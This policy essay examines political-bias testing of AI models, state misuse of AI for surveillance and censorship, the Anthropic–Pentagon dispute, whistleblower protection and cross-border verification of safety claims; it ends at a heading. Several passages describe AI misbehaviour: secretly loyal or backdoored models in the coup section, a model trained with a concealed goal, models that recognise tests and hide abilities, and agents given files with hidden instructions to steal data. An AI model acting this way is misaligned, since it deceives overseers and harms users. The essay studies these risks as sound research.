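Claude's grades did not rank Claude first, which is some evidence against obvious favouritism. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two American models may agree because they were trained on similar text, so their agreement is stronger evidence of consistency than of neutrality. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the largest disagreement concerned Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

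Anthropic's set-up of the models may have mattered more than the choice of grader. Anthropic tested Claude with its standing instructions, which the company had recently rewritten. According to Fortune (2025), these included avoiding unsolicited political opinions and using neutral terms. GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions. Anthropic disclosed this and warned that such instructions can noticeably change the results, so GPT-5's lower score may partly reflect the set-up. The test also covered mainly American politics and used only single questions, although people often argue with a chatbot over many turns.

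A company that sells to the government has a conflict of interest even if every number it publishes is correct. It chooses the definition of bias, the questions, the grader and when to publish, and it knows which results its customer wants. Anthropic reduced the problem by publishing its questions and grading instructions, so critics can rerun the test with different choices. OpenAI published sample questions and a simplified version of its instructions, so outsiders can assess its approach but cannot repeat the test exactly.

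### Testing without the state's definition

Researchers can credibly test models for political bias when a state has defined neutrality, as long as they do not have to adopt its definition and readers do not expect a single verdict. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and any claim that a model is "neutral" depends on how bias is defined. People who disagree about Chinese politics can still check whether a model helps with a petition in Canada and refuses in China, because that finding depends much less on the definition.

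Public questions make such checks possible. Liu and colleagues published all 228 of their English requests, and Pan and Xu published their 145 questions in both languages. But a developer can train a model to handle published questions well without changing how it handles others. Testers could keep a second set private until after the test, preferably at a university abroad that neither the developer nor its government controls.

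Testers should score the same answers against several baselines and publish each result separately. When Taiwan's flag was described as "a flag of Taiwan Province", Yang and colleagues counted this as reframing, but a Chinese official would call it correct. A second score could record whether the model told the user that Taiwan's status is disputed. In the United States, testers could grade answers about diversity programmes once by the administration's standard and once by the standard of its critics. If a model does badly on every baseline, the finding no longer depends on whose politics the tester shares. A fair version of CAISI's test would include talking points from Washington, London and other capitals as well as Beijing.

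Graders should come from different countries, because changing the grader alone halved the gap that Yang and colleagues found. Chinese models could be useful graders despite the restrictions on them, since three of them classified political requests accurately even when they did not fulfil them. If a Chinese grader also rated a Chinese model's answer as slanted, that would be especially good evidence. Human graders are still needed to assess slant, and testers should publish how often they disagreed.

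Somebody must also be free to publish the results. A researcher in Beijing would take a serious risk by showing that a Chinese model repeats propaganda, and a foreign researcher in the United States who studies misinformation may worry about getting or keeping a visa. Researchers elsewhere can do and publish much of this work because they can use most of these models online. The versions that government agencies buy are harder to check. An agency can give a model its own standing instructions, so a good score for the public version would not show how the model answers officials.

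## Studying how states misuse AI

To learn whether police use AI to track dissidents, a researcher needs records that the police keep. The government that runs the police may also fund the researcher's university, decide who can enter or leave the country, review findings before publication and prosecute people who publish without permission.

State misuse of AI is therefore the hardest subject to study where political speech is limited. Neither China's AI safety frameworks nor the American testing centre's remit covers state misuse.

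Researchers also have to decide what counts as misuse. A government can legalise almost any surveillance, so judging only by whether a use is lawful would favour the countries with the worst laws. Human rights treaties offer an outside standard, but officials may dismiss it as political. Researchers can judge the same facts by several standards, as in tests for political bias, provided they first report what a system did, to whom and on whose authority.

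### Who holds the evidence

| Kind of misuse | Evidence a researcher needs | Who holds it | What outsiders can sometimes get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Which databases and cameras officials have linked, whom they searched for, and on what legal authority | Police, intelligence agencies and their contractors | Tender notices, leaked software |
| Censorship and propaganda | Lists of banned topics, deletion records, instructions to people who run fake accounts | Online platforms, propaganda officials | Results of posting test messages |
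| Repression by police or army | Whom a system flagged, how often it was wrong, and what happened to those people | Police, army, courts | Testimony from former detainees and officers |
| Seizure of power | Who controls the most capable models, what hidden instructions they have, and how officials use them | AI companies, political leaders, security services | Company policies, tests of public models |

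Outsiders already know that many such systems exist. Hussain cites reports that a Chinese police platform, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, links identity cards to people's physical characteristics and looks for behaviour officials consider a sign of instability. Police sometimes act on its uncertain predictions. Another Chinese programme, Sharp Eyes, combines cameras, number-plate readers and mapping tools. Iranian agencies have used software to estimate public attitudes, and Venezuela may have used AI-generated newsreaders to spread disinformation.

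It is much harder to find out how often these systems are wrong. Suppose police screen 10 million people for 1,000 who are planning violence, and the software catches 90% of the plotters but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so more than 99% of those flagged will be innocent. To calculate this share for a real system, a researcher would need the list of people flagged and a record of what each had done, and the police hold both. If the system targets peaceful critics, a low error rate doesn't make it acceptable, because identifying them is itself an abuse.

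AI companies can sometimes see misuse that researchers cannot. In 2025 OpenAI reported an operation it called "Peer Review", in which users apparently linked to China had asked ChatGPT for help with a tool for monitoring social media. OpenAI could detect this because they used its ordinary service. A company cannot see such use when an agency runs a model on its own secure network or downloads one with open weights.

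### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) used Chinese government contracts to study whether surveillance technology helps officials control protest. The researchers worked at MIT, Harvard and the London School of Economics. According to ScienceBlog, their data included nearly 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019 and 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, the latter taken from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports.

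Beraja and his colleagues found that places with more unrest later bought more facial-recognition AI. Beraja told MIT News that the buyers included municipal police departments. To test whether the purchases reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely protests are and which officials do not control. Directly comparing protests in places that bought a lot and places that bought little would have been misleading, because police buy more where they expect trouble. Weather that favoured protests led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

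The firms that won these contracts also later developed more new software, including for commercial customers. So political control may help China's AI industry, contrary to the common view that repression holds back innovation.

Censorship could distort the result about protest. Suppose a city has 100 protests a year and the press reports half of them. After police install cameras, the number falls to 90, but officials also tighten control of the press, which now reports only 40%. The database would show a 28% fall, from 50 protests to 36, when the real fall was 10%. The weather comparison does not solve this problem if the places that bought more cameras also became better at keeping protests out of the news.

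A scholar in China could have collected the same contracts and might have been able to publish the finding about innovation. But a Chinese journal would be very unlikely to accept the finding that police buy the technology to suppress unrest, even though some of the evidence came from the government's own records.

### AI and censorship in China

Evidence about AI censorship is less systematic. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), an essay published by the Carnegie Endowment, summarises other people's research. Nathan Law is a former Hong Kong legislator and democracy activist who lives in exile, and Hong Kong police have offered a reward for information leading to his arrest. He could not safely have published the essay in Hong Kong or mainland China.

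One of his examples began in September 2025, when a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of the messaging app WeChat sent a colleague a joke about it. The message appeared on the sender's computer but disappeared from his phone, and the colleague never received it. Another user sent the same phrase and got the same result. Anyone with two accounts can run this test, but it cannot show whether a person or a machine blocked the message, or who gave the order.

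Law's main argument concerns what scholars call the "authoritarian data problem". Censorship software learns from examples of forbidden speech. When a government punishes such speech, people stop posting it or switch to puns and coded phrases, so the software has fewer examples. Adding posts from foreign platforms helps only partly, because people there write about Chinese politics differently. Platforms therefore still need human censors for ambiguous cases.

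Newer models may have weakened this argument. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, Chinese chatbots could usually tell political criticism from calls to organise, even when they refused to help with either. But the requests were in plain English, and a new pun might still get past the same models. Law also has a political reason to emphasise the censors' weaknesses, because he wants to encourage dissidents.

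AI's effect on the cost of surveillance is also uncertain. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed for mass surveillance. Law thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced China's total spending on public security, which a Taiwanese institute estimated at 1.33 trillion yuan for 2019, more than the official military budget. Both could be right, because a government that can watch each person more cheaply may watch more people. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the government's secret budgets.

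### AI-enabled coups

Nobody has yet seized a country with AI, so research on the danger relies mainly on argument and history. The most detailed treatment is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research non-profit in Oxford. They start from the fact that anyone who seizes power needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. Coups have failed when enough of them refused. If AI systems could do this work, a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate.

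"AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought paper, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty that remains when other organisations adopt the model. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack or develop weapons. Proposed safeguards include training models to refuse to help with a coup, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the same capabilities.

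The argument is plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how likely such a coup is. Past coups involved human soldiers, and nobody knows how much of their work AI could take over, or how soon. A sceptic can also point out that courts, rival agencies and foreign governments would have AI too. That objection holds only if their systems are similarly strong, which is why exclusive access matters so much to the argument.

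Researchers can test some aspects of state misuse of AI. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only send the model questions, without access to its parameters or training data. Researchers outside government usually have even less access to a model that an army uses, because they cannot send it questions.

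The coup research was done in Britain and deals largely with democracies, including the United States. An American think tank could legally publish it, but a Chinese researcher could hardly publish a paper on how China's leader might use AI to escape control by his own army and party.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War began over how the military might misuse AI. The company had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and by January 2026 its terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic kept only two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

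Those limits existed only in the contract. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic could not enforce them technically, read the department's prompts or see directly how the department used the model. The company therefore could not have told the public whether officials had ever used Claude to watch Americans.

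Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that the company did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal decisions without human control. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

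On 24 February Secretary Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" and threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. When President Trump announced the federal ban the next day, he called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it, even work unrelated to defence.

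#### The government's case

The government's strongest argument is that Anthropic's unelected managers shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes surveillance law, and courts interpret it. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation because it disagrees with the law, private companies can set military policy, and the next company may have worse reasons than Anthropic's. Hegseth accused the firm of seeking "veto power" over the military's operational decisions.

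Officials also had a practical worry. Michael said Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called in real time, which might be impossible during an attack. The appeals court majority said an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an important operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

These are good reasons for the department to choose another supplier, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but weaker reasons for telling contractors to stop all business with the company. The public also can't easily check whether a secret use is lawful. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for years, with approval from a court that met in secret. The public learned the details in 2013 from a leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor. Two years later a federal appeals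 court ruled that Congress had never authorised the programme.

#### The rulings

The two courts reached different results partly because they applied different laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures in her case in March and ruled five months later that they were retaliation for the company's speech. The law she applied concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic had shown that it could not alter or switch off a model after the department installed it, and that the department tested each new version before use. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of the company as an unacceptable security risk.

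The D.C. Circuit reviewed the exclusion under a 2018 procurement law. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during an active conflict. In September a majority upheld it. The law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority ruled that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic could not switch off an installed model, but it shaped the next one through training, and the department could not keep using old versions forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) also summarises the dissent by Judge Karen Henderson. She read "manipulate" to mean deceptive or subversive acts, which would not cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever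 replaced Anthropic would face the same threat.

By late November the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force, but Lin's ruling had struck down the other designation, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small number of cases to predict from.

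Anthropic estimated that the original measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. So another company that discovers its model is unsafe for some military purpose now has a strong reason to tell only officials. But the lawsuits made public the emails and the government's four-page justification, which researchers could not otherwise have read. Independent courts can therefore provide evidence about state misuse as well as protect people who complain about it.

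### The June 2026 memorandum

On 6 June 2026, while both cases were under way, Trump issued a national security memorandum on AI. Klare (2026) reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that the memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens. It also requires agencies to test and verify the AI systems they use for national security.

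The ban gives officials an explicit instruction to cite when a superior asks for something illegal, but it does not go as far as Anthropic's limit. The department had always said it wanted Claude only for lawful purposes, so a ban on unlawful surveillance does not change its position. If the law allows an agency to buy location data on millions of people and analyse it with AI, the memorandum's ban would not obviously stop it. Whether it would depends on what "unauthorized" means, and officials give the authorisation.

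The memorandum also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. Klare connects this to the Anthropic dispute and reads it as an attempt to stop companies from setting similar limits in future. A government needs some way to drop an unreliable supplier, but this provision means that the company best placed to notice that a model is unsuitable for surveillance has more to lose by insisting on a restriction. Outsiders also have no published list of surveillance uses that they could use to check whether agencies obey the ban.

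### Can outsiders fill the gap?

One reply to the sceptic is that people outside a government's reach can study what its own researchers cannot. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that police in Xinjiang used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. With help from a security company in Berlin, its researchers took the app apart and found what it prompted officers to record and which behaviour it flagged as suspicious, including using unusually large amounts of electricity. These findings came from the software itself and did not depend on witnesses, but the researchers could not tell from the app how many people the police had detained because of it.

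Leaks can also show how the parts of a system work together. Law describes an analysis by the research group InterSecLab of leaked material about Chinese surveillance and censorship technology sold abroad. In these systems, AI flags suspicious users or internet traffic, then human analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do. But whoever leaks a set of documents chooses what to include, and a forger could add false ones. Researchers can check the documents against public contracts or working software, although publishing too much detail may help the authorities find the source.

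Procurement records carry less risk because governments publish them. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites a collection of Chinese military tenders from the second half of 2025 that specified tools based on DeepSeek. American federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their unclassified uses of AI, and the combined list for 2024 has more than 2,000 entries. Audits have found that agencies leave out many uses and categorize others inconsistently. These records show what an agency bought or admitted to using, but not what its staff do with the system every day.

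Researchers can estimate how much an inventory omits by comparing it with an independent list. Suppose a city's inventory lists 200 AI systems, and journalists searching contracts find 50, of which 20 are in the inventory. The inventory contains 40% of the systems the journalists found. If it contains the same share of all the city's systems, the city has about 200 ÷ 0.4, or 500. The real total is probably higher, because a secret system is likely to be missing from both lists.

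Scientific papers are a similarly incomplete record. CSET's *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, which counts research on the visual surveillance of people, notes that such counts exclude classified work and unpublished industry research. The counts can show where scientific interest is growing, but a fall in published papers could mean either that researchers lost interest or that an army started classifying their work.

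Exiled researchers understand the language, the institutions and the coded speech that foreign scholars miss, and they often have contacts who still live in the country. Those contacts bear most of the risk. Police can question a researcher's relatives or trace a document to the few employees who had access to it, and some China scholars avoid certain projects for this reason. Exiles may also have strong political views about the government they left, so readers should check their claims against other evidence, as they would a government's claims about itself.

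Outsiders can prove that a government misuses AI, but they can almost never show convincingly that it does not. A leaked police app can prove that a system exists, while ten years without a leak could mean either that there is no such system or that the police keep secrets well. To support a claim that an agency does not use AI against dissidents, an inspector would need to see the agency's systems and logs, choose which records to examine, and be free to publish evidence of misuse.

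### Protection for whistleblowers

People inside an agency or its supplier can see systems that researchers cannot. The law in the United States, the European Union and China protects them more when they report misconduct to the authorities than when they give the evidence to a researcher.

Most American federal employees may report lawbreaking or abuse of authority, and can go to the press if the information is not classified and no other law bars its release. Intelligence staff have to use official channels, such as an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress. Employees of defence contractors are protected when they report to Congress or an inspector general, but not when they go to a newspaper. Anyone who leaks classified information can be charged under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted the public interest as a defence. The official channels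 also depend partly on the president, who dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the one at the Defense Department.

American AI laws do little to close this gap. California's 2025 law on frontier models protects some company employees who warn of catastrophic risks, but its definition of those risks excludes lawful federal government activity. The law would do little to protect an Anthropic employee who had evidence that the government was using Claude for legal but abusive surveillance.

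In the EU, a 2019 directive protects workers in companies and public bodies who report breaches of EU law in areas such as product safety and data protection. Since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, which bans some police uses of AI, such as predicting from a profile alone that a person will commit a crime. Whistleblowers may go public if the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger. The directive therefore gives a police contractor in the EU a clearer way to report misuse than one in the US has. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the directive leaves the protection of classified information to other laws.

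China's constitution gives citizens the right to report officials who break the law, and its criminal code punishes officials who retaliate. An engineer could use these protections to report a police officer who sells surveillance data for profit. These rules offer little help against surveillance that the party has ordered. Giving evidence of it to a researcher abroad could count as supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners, which can carry a life sentence. The anti-espionage law, as revised in 2023, also covers other documents and data related to national security and interests, so an engineer cannot be sure that even an unclassified file is safe to share.

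## When other countries believe a safety claim

Chinese law makes it dangerous for an engineer to give foreigners evidence of police surveillance, but governments hear many other claims about AI from abroad. A ministry in Brasília may read that a Chinese laboratory found that a model could help people make weapons, or that American officials tested a model and were satisfied. The ministry can't question the people who did the work, and it may suspect that their government wanted a certain answer. It has good reason to believe a claim that it can check, or one that the speaker would clearly have preferred not to make.

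### Rerunning the test

A foreign institute can check a safety claim most directly by repeating the test on the same model. If the model has open weights, the institute needs only computers, the test questions and the settings. A rerun can confirm the reported behaviour, but the institute still won't know whether the laboratory tested other models without reporting them.

A rerun also needs enough questions. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai reports that a model answered 52 of 100 dangerous questions, and an institute in London finds that it answers 46 of another 100 questions of the same kind. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 40% of the time, so the institute has no grounds for an accusation. If each had used 2,000 questions and got the same percentages, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

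Honest testers in both cities can also make the same mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now recognise tests more often, and a model that hides an ability from one laboratory may hide it from the other too.

### Publishing methods and raw results

When a model's weights are closed, foreign readers depend more on what the testers publish. Full transcripts let them check the arithmetic and see whether the questions were too easy or the grading too generous. Readers still have to trust that the transcripts are genuine and that nobody removed the worst ones.

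An official network of AI institutes finished its first guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. It covers how to choose benchmarks, match settings and scoring rules between tests, get a model to show its full ability, and keep logs. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, also describes the Canadian institute's case for "selective disclosure". Under this approach, evaluators disclose a test's purpose and method but withhold test questions about weapons or hacking and details of how they got past a model's safeguards.

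Keeping test questions private is sensible for an evaluator whom readers already trust, but a distrustful government may wonder what else the evaluator has withheld. The evaluator could show the questions in confidence to an institute in a third country, which could then say publicly whether they were a fair test.

### Joint tests

The network behind the guidance dates from 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States; China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed the network from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

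The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint exercises, mainly to compare methods. In the first, in November 2024, members tested one model on two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), as NIST reported. The second compared tests in different languages, as the network described in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

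The third was the largest, and it examined AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part of it, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Testers gave two models simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The testers worked in nine languages, including Mandarin, Farsi and Kiswahili. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and then people graded it.

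UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports a low pass rate for agents, about 40% in English. The best rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. In an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversation, the best results were about 99%. On some tasks, however, an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools, so a failure did not always mean that the agent had done harm.

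The judge models disagreed with the human graders in 23% and 28% of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. The real disagreement may be larger, because the human graders could see the models' verdicts while grading. Institutes that all rely on the same judge model could therefore agree with each other and all be too optimistic.

In the other part of the exercise, on hacking, institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran the same two benchmarks on two open-source models and then varied the settings. One model became less accurate when the testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. The agents also ran into software bugs in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may have understated what they could do. A foreign government whose score differs from that of the original testers should look for causes like these before it suspects fraud.

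Agreement between institutes that answer to different governments is good evidence that none of them invented a result. The third exercise is less useful to someone choosing a product, because the testers kept the models anonymous. The United States is a member but was not one of the nine participants, and Beijing might not find agreement among Western countries and their partners very persuasive. Smaller groups can run joint tests too. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* describes one by Singapore and South Korea, in which agents sometimes finished routine office tasks correctly while mishandling private data. A test by one Chinese and one American institute would be harder to arrange, but each side would have a strong motive to catch the other's errors.

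### Evaluators inside companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company can test a closed model and examine records that the company would not publish. They can confirm that a test took place and that the company ran it on the model it is selling. Their contract determines how much they can disclose.

A foreign government may also care who chose and paid the evaluators. An American firm's report on an American company may not reassure Beijing. Sending a Chinese evaluator would require Washington's consent, which may be hard to get after June's brief restriction on foreigners' use of Anthropic's models. Evaluators from a country on good terms with both governments might be acceptable, provided they could publicly report any test the company blocked.

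### Technical verification

Some checks rely on trust in mathematics or equipment rather than in people. A laboratory can compute a hash, a short code derived from a file, for its model and for its private test questions, and publish both codes on the day of the test. Changing even one number in the model would change its code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. An inspector who later receives the files can confirm that they are the originals.

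A hash does not prove that the laboratory ran the test or that the questions were any good. A sealed computer could help show that the test was run by recording which model it ran and signing the record electronically. Both governments would then have to trust whoever built the computer, which would be hard while they are restricting each other's access to technology.

### The precedent of nuclear test monitoring

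Nuclear test monitoring produced trust between governments without relying on free speech. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground, and instruments on other continents record it whatever the testing government says and whether or not its scientists can speak freely. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its monitoring network operates around the world, measuring vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive material in the air. Governments that have signed the treaty can see the data themselves. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

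Monitoring worked best after the two sides had calibrated it together. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit, but many seismologists disagreed. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries vibrations better than the rock under Nevada, so a formula based on American tests overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. Joint AI tests serve a similar purpose when they show that a difference in scores comes from the test settings.

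Nuclear monitoring is a good precedent for trusting an answer to one narrow question that both sides have defined in advance, but it differs from checking AI safety claims in several ways. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but not a model's ability to help with a weapon. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what its computers are learning. Governments broadly agree on what a nuclear explosion is, but they have no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. A model might also behave differently because someone is measuring it, which a bomb cannot do. And seismic data gave other countries no information about broader political conditions, such as how the Soviet police treated dissidents.

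### Admissions against interest

A foreign government needs no equipment to ask what the speaker stood to lose by making a safety claim. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such an admission invites regulation, so even readers who distrust the companies have some reason to believe it. That reason is weaker than it first seems, because the admission also advertises how capable the models are.

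Other countries have less reason to believe a safety claim when it is an accusation against a rival. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" while arguing that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

An admission can also distract from something worse. The Soviet delegation that explained the Chernobyl accident in Vienna conceded one design flaw but didn't mention the flaw in the control rods.

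### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing governments have to a shared account of the science. It grew out of a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 people write it. Outside specialists review the early drafts. A full draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

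The panel gave only technical feedback on the 2026 edition, and the writers had full discretion over the content, so governments could comment through their nominees but not delete text. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which gives them more reason to stand by the text but also more power to weaken it. For the AI report, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) sets out rules under which contributors try to reach consensus and the text can record dissenting views.

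The panel's published list of nominators includes China but not the United States, though scientists from both countries took part. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The listed company reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese developer. Britain's AI Security Institute supplies much of the secretariat, which could make a suspicious reader trust the panel less.

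A foreign ministry can be fairly confident that a statement reflects the published evidence if experts from rival countries have reviewed it. But the report summarises existing research, so it cannot include results that a government has suppressed. The 2026 edition is also narrower than its predecessor. It focuses on risks at the frontier of AI and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new United Nations panel. None of its risk chapters is devoted to government surveillance or repression.

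### Talks between the United States and China

On 20 September 2026 Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). PBS News reported further progress on the channel in mid-October. By November the planned talks also covered sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

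A government that warns its rival of a runaway model or a serious hack is admitting, against its own interest, that something went wrong at home, so the rival has good reason to take the warning seriously. Silence is harder to interpret. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Unless the two governments agree on which incidents to report, six months without an alert could mean that nothing happened, that officials judged an incident too small to report, or that they hid it.

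The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) gives their public positions in its headline. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. This promise is much harder to check than a nuclear test ban, because a strike looks the same from outside whether or not an officer approved it. The alert channel requires less of both sides, and if one government's warnings repeatedly prove accurate, the other will have some reason to believe the next one.

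### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is broader and also voluntary. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups as its first signatories. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta appear on neither list.

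The declaration's signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. This would make results from different countries easier to compare. But the declaration does not specify who decides what is sensitive or require anyone to list the tests whose findings stay secret, so a government could hide an embarrassing result without violating the agreement.

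Developers also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The text supports that criticism, since it sets no deadlines or penalties. Its commitment to checking is also tentative. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the version Canada published omits the word, and the declaration never explains what verification would involve.

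### Four invented claims

The table grades four invented claims as a foreign government might on first reading them.

| Claim | Accuracy | Completeness | Checkability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory reports that an open-weight model answered 40% of its questions about making biological weapons | Probably good | Fair; covers one danger in one model | High, if the laboratory shares its questions in confidence |
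| A state body denies that its police misuse AI | Unknown | Poor | Almost none |
| American officials say that they tested a closed model and found it safe, but publish nothing else | Unknown | Poor | Low |
| A company reports that its model scored 94% for even-handedness on public prompts | Good for those prompts | Poor outside the politics they cover | High while the same version is available |

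The Chinese result is the most credible because any well-equipped foreign institute could expose a false number within weeks. The laboratory would also gain little by exaggerating the danger of a Chinese model, though it might gain from exaggerating the danger of an American one. If it had reported that the model answered only 2% of the questions, foreign testers would also need to test a retrained version, because someone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing.

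A ministry's denial that its police track dissidents is almost worthless as evidence, whichever country it comes from, because a ministry whose police did track them would issue the same denial. A narrower statement, such as that the ministry had never bought a particular system, would be more useful because researchers could look for the contract.

The American assurance may well be true, since government testers can have skilled staff and unusual access to models. But it has the same gaps as a statement that a model has passed the White House's secret review. The officials could improve its grade without revealing secrets if they published the dangers they tested for and their pass mark, and let the British institute repeat part of the test.

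The company's bias score is easy to reproduce, but it isn't very informative to a ministry in Brasília if the prompts concern American gun laws and abortion. The ministry should add its own private questions about Brazilian politics.

### Accepting too much and dismissing too much

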